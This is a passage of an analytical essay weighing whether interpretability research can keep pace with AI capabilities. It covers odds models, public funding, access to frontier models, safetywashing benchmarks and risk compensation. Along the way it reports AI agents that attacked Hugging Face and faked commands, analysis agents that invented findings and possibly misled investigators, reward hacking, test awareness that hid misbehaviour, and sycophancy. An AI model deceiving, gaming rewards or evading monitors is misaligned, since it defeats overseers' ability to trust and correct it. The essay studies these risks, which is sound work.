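The k cancels, so the odds do not change. Both dates simply arrive sooner. This is true however large k is, and even if nobody knows its size in advance. Only a relative gain helps. If AI speeds up interpretability r times as much as it speeds up capabilities, the chance becomes rd/(u + rd). With the original figures of 7.5 and 2 years:

| Speed-up of interpretability relative to capabilities (r) | Chance that understanding comes first |
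|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 21% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 3.75 | 50% |
| about 34 | 90% |

METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that capabilities progress there has already roughly doubled in speed, at least on well-specified tasks. If AI had not sped up Anthropic's interpretability work at all, the chance that understanding arrives before danger would have fallen from 21% to 12%. Interpretability would also need to double in speed to bring the chance back to 21%.

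Speeding up both sides equally can even make matters worse, because some of the work cannot go faster. Suppose that once researchers have a working scan, outside testers need six months to confirm that it works, however clever the AI is. The 21% falls to 18%. If AI then makes all the other research on both sides four times faster, the figure falls to 11%, because the six months of testing take up a much larger share of the time available.

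A large supply of AI researchers should help interpretability more than capability research if interpretability is short of people and capability research is short of chips. Many interpretability experiments need little computing power, because a researcher can rerun an existing model and change one activation at a time. Capability research often needs large training runs to test whether an idea works, and adding AI researchers does not reduce the computing power those runs need.

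The case against expecting AI to speed up interpretability is that AI has improved most on work that is easy to check. Epoch AI cautions that tasks whose correctness is harder to verify may not have sped up as much as its headline results suggest. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Researchers can judge a new training method by its benchmark score, but they have no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of what a model was thinking. Some interpretability work does have a score, such as how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds an activation or whether an auditor finds a planted motive, and AI should be able to improve those scores quickly. People would still have to judge whether a higher score means better understanding of a motive that nobody planted.

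The investigation of the July attack is a useful test of automated analysis, although it examined transcripts rather than activations. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators say they could not have done the work in the time available without them.

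They also say that the agents were often unreliable. One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked commands. The agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and one described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators believed that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

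This is one case with a model that developers have since surpassed, and the investigators thought better prompts would have solved part of the problem. Still, AI made the analysis much faster without making it equally trustworthy, and people could not check the output as fast as the agents produced it. Interpretability research on a large model faces a similar problem, with millions of features to describe and few people to check the descriptions. Its raw output should grow very quickly, but the amount that people can rely on, which is what counts for u, will probably grow more slowly.

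The relative speed-up also depends on how companies use their AI researchers. A developer with thousands of them could assign most to interpretability or most to the next model. To defend scaling with this reply, a developer would have to explain how it divides that labour and show that interpretability is catching up with capabilities, not merely getting faster.

### Public money for interpretability

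Governments could speed up interpretability research directly by funding it. The most detailed proposal is the Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*. Like the calculation above, it starts from Amodei's estimate of 5 to 10 years for interpretability, which it compares with forecasts of human-level AI as early as 2027. It warns that without more funding, policymakers may have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind by waiting.

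The memo recommends that the White House's science council name interpretability a strategic priority in its national plan for AI research. It also recommends that Congress fund this work through agencies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The money could go to grants, prizes, tax credits or promises to buy tools that do not exist yet. Federal agencies would also sign research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, which would attack systems meant for high-stakes use and try to fix the weaknesses they find. Agencies buying AI would favor more interpretable systems, for instance by counting a system's opacity as part of its cost.

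Grants and research agreements are the strongest part of the memo. They could pay academics and small organisations to do work that has little commercial value and to test companies' tools independently. The preference for buying more interpretable systems is harder to put into practice, because it requires ranking systems by how interpretable they are. The memo concedes that this is difficult at present and suggests that the government's standards institute start developing measures. Until those measures exist, a company could win contracts by offering explanations that merely sound good.

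The memo doesn't give a total amount of funding, so nobody can say how much it would speed up the research. Even a large effect would take time, since the plan has to pass through a national strategy, the agencies' budget requests and a vote in Congress before researchers receive any money. Suppose the funding eventually doubled the speed of interpretability research and did nothing for capabilities. If it took effect immediately, the chance that understanding arrives before danger would rise from the original 21% to 35%. If it took effect after two years, the chance would rise only to 27%, because in more than half of cases one or the other would already have arrived.

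## Whether understanding AI requires building more capable AI

People who describe a race between interpretability and capabilities treat them as separate lines of research. But if researchers can learn to understand models only by studying ever more capable ones, a developer that slowed down would delay that understanding as well as the danger. Anthropic has held a version of this view since at least 2023, when its *Core views on AI safety* gave the need for safety research on frontier models as a major reason for the company's existence.

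### The case for studying frontier models

Anthropic gave four reasons for doing safety research on large models. First, the most serious faults may appear only in models close to human level. Second, some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a person judge who is right. Third, the models that matter most are future ones, so researchers need to see how faults and remedies change as models grow. Fourth, if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only experiments on them could provide compelling evidence of the danger.

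In September 2026, Amodei used a similar argument to explain why calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense to him. He said the models of that time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so slowing down to study such risks in them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

The argument is strong for faults of this kind. Nobody could have learned how hundreds of agents divide up an attack by studying a model that loses track of its task after a few steps. The argument is weaker for the basic machinery of neural networks. Biologists learned how cells switch genes on and off by studying bacteria, and the basic principle carries over to human cells, though bacteria taught them no psychology. Interpretability researchers need both kinds of knowledge. Anthropic's plans in 2023 included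 training traits such as deception into small models that were too weak to be dangerous, and measuring how the traits changed with size. It did not plan to do this with models capable of serious harm.

### Access, building and speed

People who argue for frontier research may mean that safety research needs access to capable models, that it needs a safety-minded company to build them, or that it needs each new model as soon as possible. These claims are often merged, but the first does not imply the others. An astronomer needs a large telescope, but she does not have to build it, and she can make discoveries with one that is a few years old.

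Anthropic argued in a footnote that it had to develop models itself because API access, which lets outsiders send a model text and receive its answers, is not enough for interpretability or for experiments that involve further training. The premise about API access is right, since an ordinary API does not reveal activations. But an interpretability researcher can read the activations of any model whose weights are available, whoever trained it.

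Researchers can get model weights without building a frontier model, either by downloading published weights or by working inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named four outside groups that would examine the company's models and safeguards from within: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work reviewing OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Apollo is to have a team of six there for four months, with access to some unreleased models and to checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training.

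Outside researchers depend on the company for access, however. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme but noted that it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A safety-minded company that builds its own models does not need permission to study them. Anthropic also argued that such a company develops the institutional knowledge to put new research into real systems quickly. That is an advantage in applying safety research, but it does not show that the research has to happen at such a company.

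A company that builds a frontier model for research can also choose when to release it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, then began releasing Claude to the public once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

Little in the 2023 document suggests that safety researchers need each new model as soon as possible. Anthropic worried about researchers who only work with systems "far behind the frontier", but a model can be several months old without being far behind. Amodei's bacteria comparison, read in context, even supports slowing down. He called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thought that an extra year or two to study them, before models reach critical capabilities, could greatly reduce the risk.

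The comparison to bacteria could justify scaling forever unless there is some criterion for when a model is advanced enough to study, because someone in 2028 could say the same about the models of 2026. Amodei implied a criterion when he complained that the models of 2023 could not act as agents or seriously deceive anyone. By that criterion, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were advanced enough to study, because they could do both.

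### Where the important results came from

Past discoveries give a rough idea of how much access researchers need. Anthropic says members of its team first found readable circuits in vision models, then extended the approach to small language models. There they discovered a mechanism that seems to drive much of in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a pattern from its input text without further training. The table lists this alongside some other findings.

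| Finding | Models studied | Who could do similar work |
|---|---|---|
| A network adds numbers by combining waves | Toy network | Anyone with a computer |
| A mechanism behind much of in-context learning | Small language models | Anyone able to train a small model |
| The steps from "Dallas" to "Austin" | Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Llama 3.1 8B | Anyone, using the Llama model |
| An internal signal of reward hacking | Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max | Anyone with enough hardware |
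| Misbehaviour that test awareness had hidden | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The developer and its guests |
| A likely motive for a false line in a script | Claude Mythos Preview | The developer and its guests |

Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the intended task. Although it is a fault of capable agents, it can be studied outside a frontier lab. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) examined three open models from other companies and found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of attempts on three common benchmarks for agents. Those figures depend on a broad definition, which includes reasoning about hidden tests and copying a solution from memory against instructions.

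The researchers compared the models' average activations on simple, artificial coding examples and found a direction that accompanies this behaviour. To check what it meant, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in an image to cheat at a map-making task. Goodfire's probes then caught cases of reward hacking that another AI model missed when it read the written reasoning.

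The last two findings in the table are about Claude models, so they could only come from studying Claude models. No one could have learned why Sonnet 4.5's rate of misbehaviour had dropped to zero without examining that model. Auditors therefore need access to frontier models, but only after a company has built them, so this need cannot be the reason for building them. Test awareness is also no longer confined to frontier models, since Goodfire saw open models recognise that they were being evaluated.

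### How far open models trail

How much a researcher loses by working only with open models depends on how far those models lag behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured an open model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached its score on a composite index of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. A model's lag measured this way grows as the model ages; Kimi's was 64 days when its weights were released on 4 November. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on task length instead and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months.

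By these measures, the best open model a researcher can download is roughly as capable as the public frontier was last summer. The true gap may be larger because, as Raschka notes, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Two models with equal benchmark scores can also have different faults.

Open models rarely come with their training data, either. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found none included the full data recipe. This is a serious gap, because Claude Opus 4.6's training data confirmed why the model sometimes answered English speakers in Russian. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, is an exception. It has released its whole process for refining a model after initial training, which Goodfire used to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes that kept the model's other improvements.

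Publishing weights is dangerous because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, as Amodei pointed out in 2025. Giving researchers access inside the developer avoids this risk. Open models also exist only because some company trains them, usually to compete. If every developer slowed down, researchers would get new open models less often but would have more time to study each one.

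### Whether researchers have exhausted existing models

Researchers are far from having learned most of what they could learn from existing models, which makes building the next one harder to defend. Amodei's figures suggest that the 30 million features found in Claude 3 Sonnet are at most about 3% of its concepts, and auditing agents still usually miss the motive planted in the altered Claude 3.5 Haiku.

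Researchers were still learning from InceptionV1, a 2014 model, in 2026, when Cammarata reinterpreted one of its best-known circuits. The model's small size let him retrain it in many versions and watch individual neurons develop, which would be far too expensive with a frontier model.

Cammarata's essay also contains some evidence that newer models are easier to learn from. In 2023, Anthropic had people rate how understandable the neurons in a small one-layer language model were. The median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Cammarata finds most neurons legible in modern models, including Kimi K3. But the tools also improved over that period, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the models. His retrained InceptionV1 became more legible through better architecture alone, which is a reason to design models better but not to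 make them larger.

New models bring new behaviour to study, such as longer reasoning that the model never writes down. Whether this justifies building the next model early depends on how much doing so speeds up research and how much closer it brings the danger from powerful AI. With median waits of 7.5 years for the full scan and 2 years for powerful AI, understanding has a 21% chance of arriving first. If building the next model early brings powerful AI three months closer, the chance falls to 19%. The model would have to shorten the wait for understanding by the same proportion, one-eighth, or about 11 months, to restore the 21% chance. If researchers instead used models three months behind the frontier, and this delayed understanding by a full three months, the chance would fall from 21% by only about half a percentage point.

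These figures overstate the harm done by a company whose rivals are about to build a similar model anyway, since the company then brings the danger forward by less than three months. But its model also adds less to research then, if safety researchers can get access to the rivals' models.

### Interpretability as a product

Progress in AI capabilities can also depend on interpretability, which can help developers build and sell more capable models. Amodei, who planned in 2025 to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage, wrote that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical jobs because they cannot set limits on its mistakes. A tool that set such limits would make those uses safer and open new markets, whose revenue could pay for further scaling.

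Goodfire's probes have a similar double use. A developer could use them to pause a training run in which the model is cheating, and to find broken or impossible tasks that teach it to cheat. Repairing those tasks should make the model more honest, and also more capable, because training would then reward it for doing the work.

OpenAI's interest in Goodfire shows how much developers value interpretability tools. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Altman and other leaders spoke with the company several times in the summer of 2026, while OpenAI's staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches. The Information also reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Anthropic was already a Goodfire backer. Goodfire reportedly turned down the acquisition because it thought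 it could be more valuable if it stayed independent.

Goodfire agreed instead to take part in OpenAI's November programme. OpenAI describes the main objective of Goodfire's assessment as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment" and its own researchers as the primary audience. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad that OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. His description is fair, because someone who debugs a training run helps the developer make a better model, whether or not the model also becomes safer.

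Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, which could also help other developers. In 2023, Anthropic tried to deal with this problem by sorting its research into types. It generally did not publish capabilities research, because it did not want to speed up the field, but it released a steady stream of safety research. It counted interpretability as "alignment science", the study of whether models are really aligned.

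People were already arguing about where to draw that line, including over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Because this method is also commercially valuable, some in AI safety doubted that developing it was really safety research. Anthropic replied that it was, since later safety methods built on it. That may well be true, and it may be true of interpretability. But a published method can improve the next model whatever its inventors intended, so calling it safety research does not show whether publishing it reduces risk overall.

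### Capability gains that look like safety

The overlap also lets developers present capability gains as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested whether common safety benchmarks make this possible. They took 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks of abilities such as knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put all the results on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results that varies most from model to model:

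capability score = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + w₁₂b₁₂

Here b₁ to b₁₂ are one model's results, and w₁ to w₁₂ are weights that are the same for every model. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results. The researchers then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

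| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, for research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding social stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
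| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The top four safety benchmarks in the table correlated with capability at least as strongly as the capability benchmarks correlated with each other, which was 67.5% on average. A developer could probably raise its scores on these four by training a larger model, without doing any safety research. The sycophancy result is evidence against inferring that scaling makes models safer, because more capable models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

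Later research by Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, complicates the picture. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety tests supposedly measuring the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. They also found that the accuracy score on BBQ, a test of social bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. This score is often the only bias result that companies report for a new model. Ren and colleagues had criticised developers for using one part of BBQ as a safety measure.

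A test's scoring method can matter as much as its content. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. When they scored models on both safe and unsafe records, the results correlated strongly with general knowledge, at 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. When they counted only how often models recognised safe records, the correlation fell to 0.16. On R-Judge's official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models.

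None of these studies tested interpretability tools, but researchers should apply the same check to them. An AI auditor may find more faults only because it runs on a more capable model. The experiment with the altered Haiku avoided this problem by changing only the auditing agent's tools, so the tools caused the improvement.

### Whether commercial value pays for safety

A common reply, which Anthropic made in 2023, is that developers have a reason to invest more in safety if alignment research also makes models more valuable. OpenAI's interest in Goodfire is evidence for this, because OpenAI considered spending over $5 billion on interpretability just after it had a serious safety failure.

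The money could even raise the chance that understanding comes first. Interpretability is a small field, so a given sum should speed it up proportionally more than capabilities research. If commercial interest made interpretability research 50% faster and capabilities research 10% faster, that chance would rise from 21% to 27%.

However, customers mostly pay for help with problems they already have, such as a loan decision that needs an explanation or a training run that has gone wrong. They have less reason to pay for evidence that a model has no hidden motive, and a seller would struggle to prove that such evidence was any good. Commercial funding will therefore probably favour the work interpretability already does best. Such funding is also a poor argument for scaling, since Goodfire attracted a multibillion-dollar approach without building a frontier model.

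## How expecting a safeguard can increase risk

Interpretability research could be well funded, make good progress and still leave the public less safe if developers build faster because they expect the tools to protect everyone. Economists have studied similar reactions in insured patients and in drivers with seat belts. They distinguish moral hazard from risk compensation, two effects that people often confuse.

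### Moral hazard and risk compensation

Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. The term comes from insurance, where a homeowner with full fire cover has little reason to pay for sprinklers. Mark Pauly argued in *The Economics of Moral Hazard* (1968) that when insured people use more medical care because the insurer pays for most of each extra visit, they are responding to its price rather than acting immorally.

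Risk compensation means behaving less cautiously because a safeguard, whether existing or expected, makes an accident seem less likely or less severe. For example, a climber with a rope may try a harder route even though only she would be hurt in a fall. This distinguishes risk compensation from moral hazard, in which people take more risk because others would bear some of the loss.

Sam Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the classic study of risk compensation, examined the safety equipment that US law had begun to require in cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without it. Peltzman concluded that the law had not reduced deaths, partly because drivers responded by taking more risks. Some of his data suggested that fewer car occupants but more pedestrians were dying. But in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving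 Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav later found that seat belts saved lives, though fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant sign that belts made people drive carelessly. An argument that relies on risk compensation therefore needs evidence about the specific case.

Peltzman's pedestrians show how the two effects can combine. A seat belt protects the driver, and if the driver then speeds up, someone on the pavement bears part of the added risk. Similarly, AI developers gain revenue and influence from moving quickly, but a company cannot lose more than it owns, so the public would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Ajeya Cotra of METR writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that scientists outside the companies would be harmed by a catastrophic loss of control but stand to gain far less than company employees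 from going faster. The employees would be harmed too, which gives them a strong personal reason to be careful, but their own losses would be a tiny part of the total.

This moral hazard would exist even without interpretability research. Interpretability may add an unusual form of risk compensation, in which a developer takes more risk because it expects a safeguard it doesn't yet have, like a driver who speeds up after ordering a seat belt but before it is installed.

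### A model of a developer's pace

A small model shows how much difference this could make. Let s be the pace at which a developer builds more capable models. Each unit of pace is worth b to the developer. The losses it expects to bear grow with the square of the pace, so doubling the pace quadruples them, and c sets their size. Let e be the share of the losses that the developer expects a safeguard to prevent. It chooses s to maximise

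bs − cs²(1 − e)

The best choice is the pace at which a little more speed would add as much expected loss as benefit, so that b = 2cs(1 − e). This gives

s = b / [2c(1 − e)]

The safeguard may work better or worse than the developer expects. If it really prevents a share a of the losses, the actual risk is proportional to s²(1 − a). Measured against the risk with no safeguard at all, that is

(1 − a) / (1 − e)²

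| Case | Pace | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 1 | 1 |
| Developer expects a 30% reduction and gets it | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Developer expects 30%, but the safeguard has not arrived | 1.43 | 2.04 |
| Developer expects 50% and gets 20% | 2 | 3.2 |
| Safeguard delivers 30%, but competition fixes the pace | 1 | 0.7 |

Even a safeguard that works exactly as promised raises the risk here, because it reduces the risk added by going faster, and the developer speeds up enough to outweigh the protection. This result assumes that each extra unit of speed is worth the same amount to the developer. If instead each doubling of speed is worth the same amount, the developer speeds up less, and a safeguard that cuts risk by 30% at any given speed, as expected, leaves the overall risk unchanged. Expecting a 50% cut and getting 20% would still raise the overall risk by a factor of 1.6.

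Taking more risk because of a safeguard can be sensible, as when a climber with a good rope chooses a harder route. If the developer bears all the losses and judges the safeguard correctly, its net benefit (benefits minus losses) rises by 43% in the second row of the table. If it expects 50% from the safeguard but gets 20%, its net benefit is 20% lower than with no safeguard, even though the safeguard works.

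Even when a developer's expectations are accurate, a safeguard can increase harm if other people bear most of the losses. Suppose the developer bears only a quarter of them. With or without a safeguard, it will choose a pace at which total losses are twice its own gain from speed. If a safeguard reduces risk by 30%, exactly as expected, the developer will speed up until both its gain and the total losses are 43% larger, so the net harm also grows by 43%. The public's gains from faster progress, such as earlier medicines, could outweigh this harm, but only if they were larger than the developer's gain.

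The last row of the table shows the hopeful case, in which rivals and investors set the pace, the developer cannot change it, and a safeguard simply reduces the risk. Most real cases probably fall in between. A 30% safeguard still leaves people safer if the developer speeds up by less than about 20% in response.

### The objection as critics make it

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie gives the fullest statement of this worry about interpretability in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He had taught the subject to newcomers to AI safety and regretted steering so many of them into it. Most of the work is about whether interpretability research will succeed, but in one part he argues that the research may do harm even when it seems to be going well.

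His first concern is a false sense of control. For example, he recalls how much he thought he understood after spending five hours on the mechanisms of a small circuit. He also notes that most tools for highlighting the parts of an image a model relied on later turned out to be misleading. In the model above, researchers who fool themselves this way raise e without raising a.

Segerie thinks people in the field make this worse by judging interpretability results more leniently than other work. Shortly before he wrote, researchers had found attacks that broke the safeguards of leading chatbots, without explaining anything about the models' internals. He suspects that the AI safety community would have been wildly excited if interpretability researchers had produced the same attacks.

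He also writes that part of safety research exists to legitimise capability research in the big labs, though he concedes that this is not unique to interpretability. He may be most troubled by the story that the research supports, in which people must build powerful and dangerous AI and then align it. He would prefer not to build it until people know how to make it safe by design. He notes that understanding a dangerous thing does not make it harmless, and gives the example of atomic bombs, which physicists understand perfectly well.

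The self-deception does sometimes happen. The experiment that seemed to move the Eiffel Tower to Rome is a good example, and Segerie cites the same editing method. He has much less evidence for his claim about the labs. He names no company that built a model sooner because of an interpretability result, and he warns readers that he erred toward overstating his claims. *Safetywashing* supports a related point, that developers can pass off capability gains as safety progress, but it did not test whether anyone builds faster as a result.

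His own preferred safeguard has the same weakness. In 2023 he thought that capable models would have to write out their plans in roughly plain English, and that reading those plans would be far easier than probing the models' internals. He gave this prediction about a 60% chance of being right. Developers did come to rely on written reasoning, and AISI now finds that it is becoming less useful for monitoring. A company could have placed too much trust in that method just as easily as in a sparse autoencoder. The objection applies to any safeguard people expect to work, and interpretability is a natural target mainly because hopes for it are so high.

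More recent critics tend to target the wider strategy. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, by Nate Soares (posting as So8res, 2026), attacks the excuse that AI companies cannot stop the race but can take part more safely than their competitors. Soares thinks that anyone who accepts responsibility for building a technology that threatens everyone's life, because they can do it more safely, has a greater responsibility to do everything possible to change the circumstances. He does not claim to know whether building it on those grounds is moral. His argument offers a useful test for risk compensation, because a developer who has come to see interpretability as a solution, rather than a poor substitute for slowing down, will push less for a slowdown.

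### Whether developers would build just as fast anyway

One objection is that money and rivalry determine the pace of scaling, regardless of what people expect from interpretability. If so, the risk in the example falls to 0.7, and Segerie's worry about the labs no longer applies. Amodei's footnote about stopping a freight train with a toe fits this view.

But the pace is not completely fixed. According to Cotra, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety after the incidents of summer 2026. This training rewards a model for good results and is how developers teach it to act as an agent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, also describes an unreleased Anthropic system called Model 2, somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, which the company planned to use only internally. He could think of several good reasons for this,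 including that the model was too specialised or too dangerous to release. Keeping a model private does not necessarily slow research, since the company can use it to build the next one. Still, these decisions show that companies have some choice in how they develop and release models.

The reply also conflicts with the justification. If the pace is the same whatever anyone expects of interpretability, then nobody chose that pace because of interpretability. The prospect of better tools would then explain why a developer feels comfortable building AI, but not why it is building it. But Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. If he means it, the company's belief in future safeguards does affect its pace, at least in that extreme case.

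### Comfort and alarm

Looking inside a model can frighten people as well as reassure them. Amodei argued in 2025 that the opacity of models made it hard to find definitive evidence of danger, and therefore hard to rally support for addressing it. Segerie, despite his doubts about interpretability, considered outreach the best argument for it he had found, partly because strange failures show people how little anyone understands these systems.

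A useful scan must sometimes flag a model. In the earlier example, 10% of models are faulty, and the scan catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Of 1,000 models, 895 pass, and the chance that any one of them is faulty falls from 10% to 4.5%. The scan flags the other 105, and for those the chance rises to 57%. Such a scan usually lowers the estimated risk a little and occasionally raises it a lot, but the average across all 1,000 models is still 10%.

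The effect of a scan depends on whether the developer responds to both clean results and flags. Scanning may do a lot of good if the developer speeds up after each clean result and slows down sharply after each flag. But if it finds an innocent explanation for every flag, scans can only speed it up. Developers can be tempted to explain away even plain behavioural evidence. Calvin's list of criticisms, which Mowshowitz reproduces, includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking strangers were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The company later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that it could have handled the matter better.

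The people closest to the research do not seem complacent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, posting as evhub (2025), considered most current models pretty well aligned but was still very worried about future ones. He first wrote the piece for colleagues at Anthropic, and he thanks Olah, Lindsey and other interpretability researchers for discussions and comments. This is evidence against the idea that interpretability makes its researchers complacent. It is weaker evidence about the company, because those researchers do not decide how many chips it orders.

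So far, the alarms that visibly changed what developers did have come from models' behaviour. The slowdowns that Cotra describes followed incidents that investigators could reconstruct from logs and written reasoning. Interpretability has also produced worrying findings, such as signs that Mythos 5.2 often represented its situation as a possible test without mentioning this in its output, but Anthropic released the model, perhaps rightly. The case for interpretability as an alarm therefore still rests mostly on what it could reveal.

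### The same worry in climate policy

Climate researchers have argued for years about a similar problem, which they call mitigation deterrence. Their safeguard is carbon removal, which means taking carbon dioxide out of the air by any method, from planting trees to building machines that filter it. The fear is that promises of large-scale removal later will delay emissions cuts now.

A carbon budget illustrates the danger. Suppose the budget allows 1,000 units of emissions, and planners expect to remove 300 units later. They can then approve 1,300 units and still plan to stay within the budget. If the technology removes only 100 units, net emissions exceed the budget by 200, even though the technology partly worked. Kevin Anderson and Glen Peters made a similar argument in *The Trouble with Negative Emissions* (2016). They objected that many scenarios for limiting warming relied on carbon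 removal at a scale nobody had demonstrated, and called it a gamble rather than an insurance policy.

Experiments on the public have given mixed results. Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues, in *The Influence of Learning about Carbon Dioxide Removal on Support for Mitigation Policies* (2017), gave nearly 1,000 American adults information about different kinds of carbon dioxide removal. Reading about machines that capture carbon from the air made climate change seem less threatening, which reduced support for cutting emissions. In some cases, other effects partly offset this indirect one. Reading about reforestation did not make the threat seem smaller.

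Christine Merk and colleagues found the opposite reaction to a different technology in *Knowledge about Aerosol Injection Does Not Reduce Individual Mitigation Efforts* (2016). They told some of their roughly 650 participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Those participants then did more to offset emissions than the others, apparently because the proposal alarmed them. Amodei hopes interpretability will alarm people too, but because of what it reveals, not because they fear the safeguard.

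Neither experiment involved people who run oil companies or set climate policy, but a historical study comes closer to these decision-makers. *The Co-evolution of Technological Promises, Modelling, Policies and Climate Change Targets* (2020), by Duncan McLaren and Nils Markusson, traces international climate targets from the 1980s onwards. As the targets changed, so did the technologies that were supposed to meet them, from nuclear power to carbon removal. McLaren and Markusson argue that promises of these technologies repeatedly allowed politicians to put off action. The pattern is suggestive, but governments had many other reasons to delay, and we can't observe what they would have done without the promises.

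For AI, the historical study is probably the better guide. A handful of companies choose the pace of frontier scaling, and their staff know far more about the technology than a survey participant does about carbon capture. They also have a much larger financial stake in believing that the safeguard will arrive. Expecting a safeguard could also affect governments, since a legislature that expects a reliable scan in a few years has a reason to delay strict rules until it arrives.

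Delay is worse in the AI case than with carbon removal, because nobody may be left in a position to use an interpretability tool that arrives after a model has escaped human control. Carbon removal that arrives twenty years late can still take carbon out of the air, though some of the damage will be permanent.

### What release decisions rest on

If interpretability were making developers overconfident, they would probably cite it among their reasons for releasing models. In 2025, Amodei thought interpretability scans would probably become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. The company's system cards now include interpretability evidence, but they mainly report measurements. The argument that the risk is acceptable is easier to find in Anthropic's separate risk reports.

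Those arguments draw on many kinds of evidence. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) relied on experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and an assessment of the current model's alignment. Anthropic's April *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, also considered how the company monitored training and how well the model could keep secrets or reason without writing anything down. Another Anthropic report, on sabotage, listed "exploratory interpretability investigations" among many other items, including exercises with deliberately misaligned models. One of that report's main claims was that the models had limited abilities.

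The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has the most elaborate argument, with eight main claims about misalignment. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without being noticed. According to Mowshowitz, the evidence is that they reason poorly when they cannot write their thoughts down, and struggle to keep particular things out of their written reasoning or to disguise their actions. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others also fail.

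Interpretability supports that claim indirectly. The tests of covert ability would mean little if the models had recognised them and held back, and Mowshowitz takes some reassurance from what natural language autoencoders revealed about this. The tools therefore help to show that a test was fair, but they do not show that a model has no hidden motive, and Anthropic does not claim that they do. Its definition of misalignment even refers to what a reasonable person would think if they fully understood a computation, for example through "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist".

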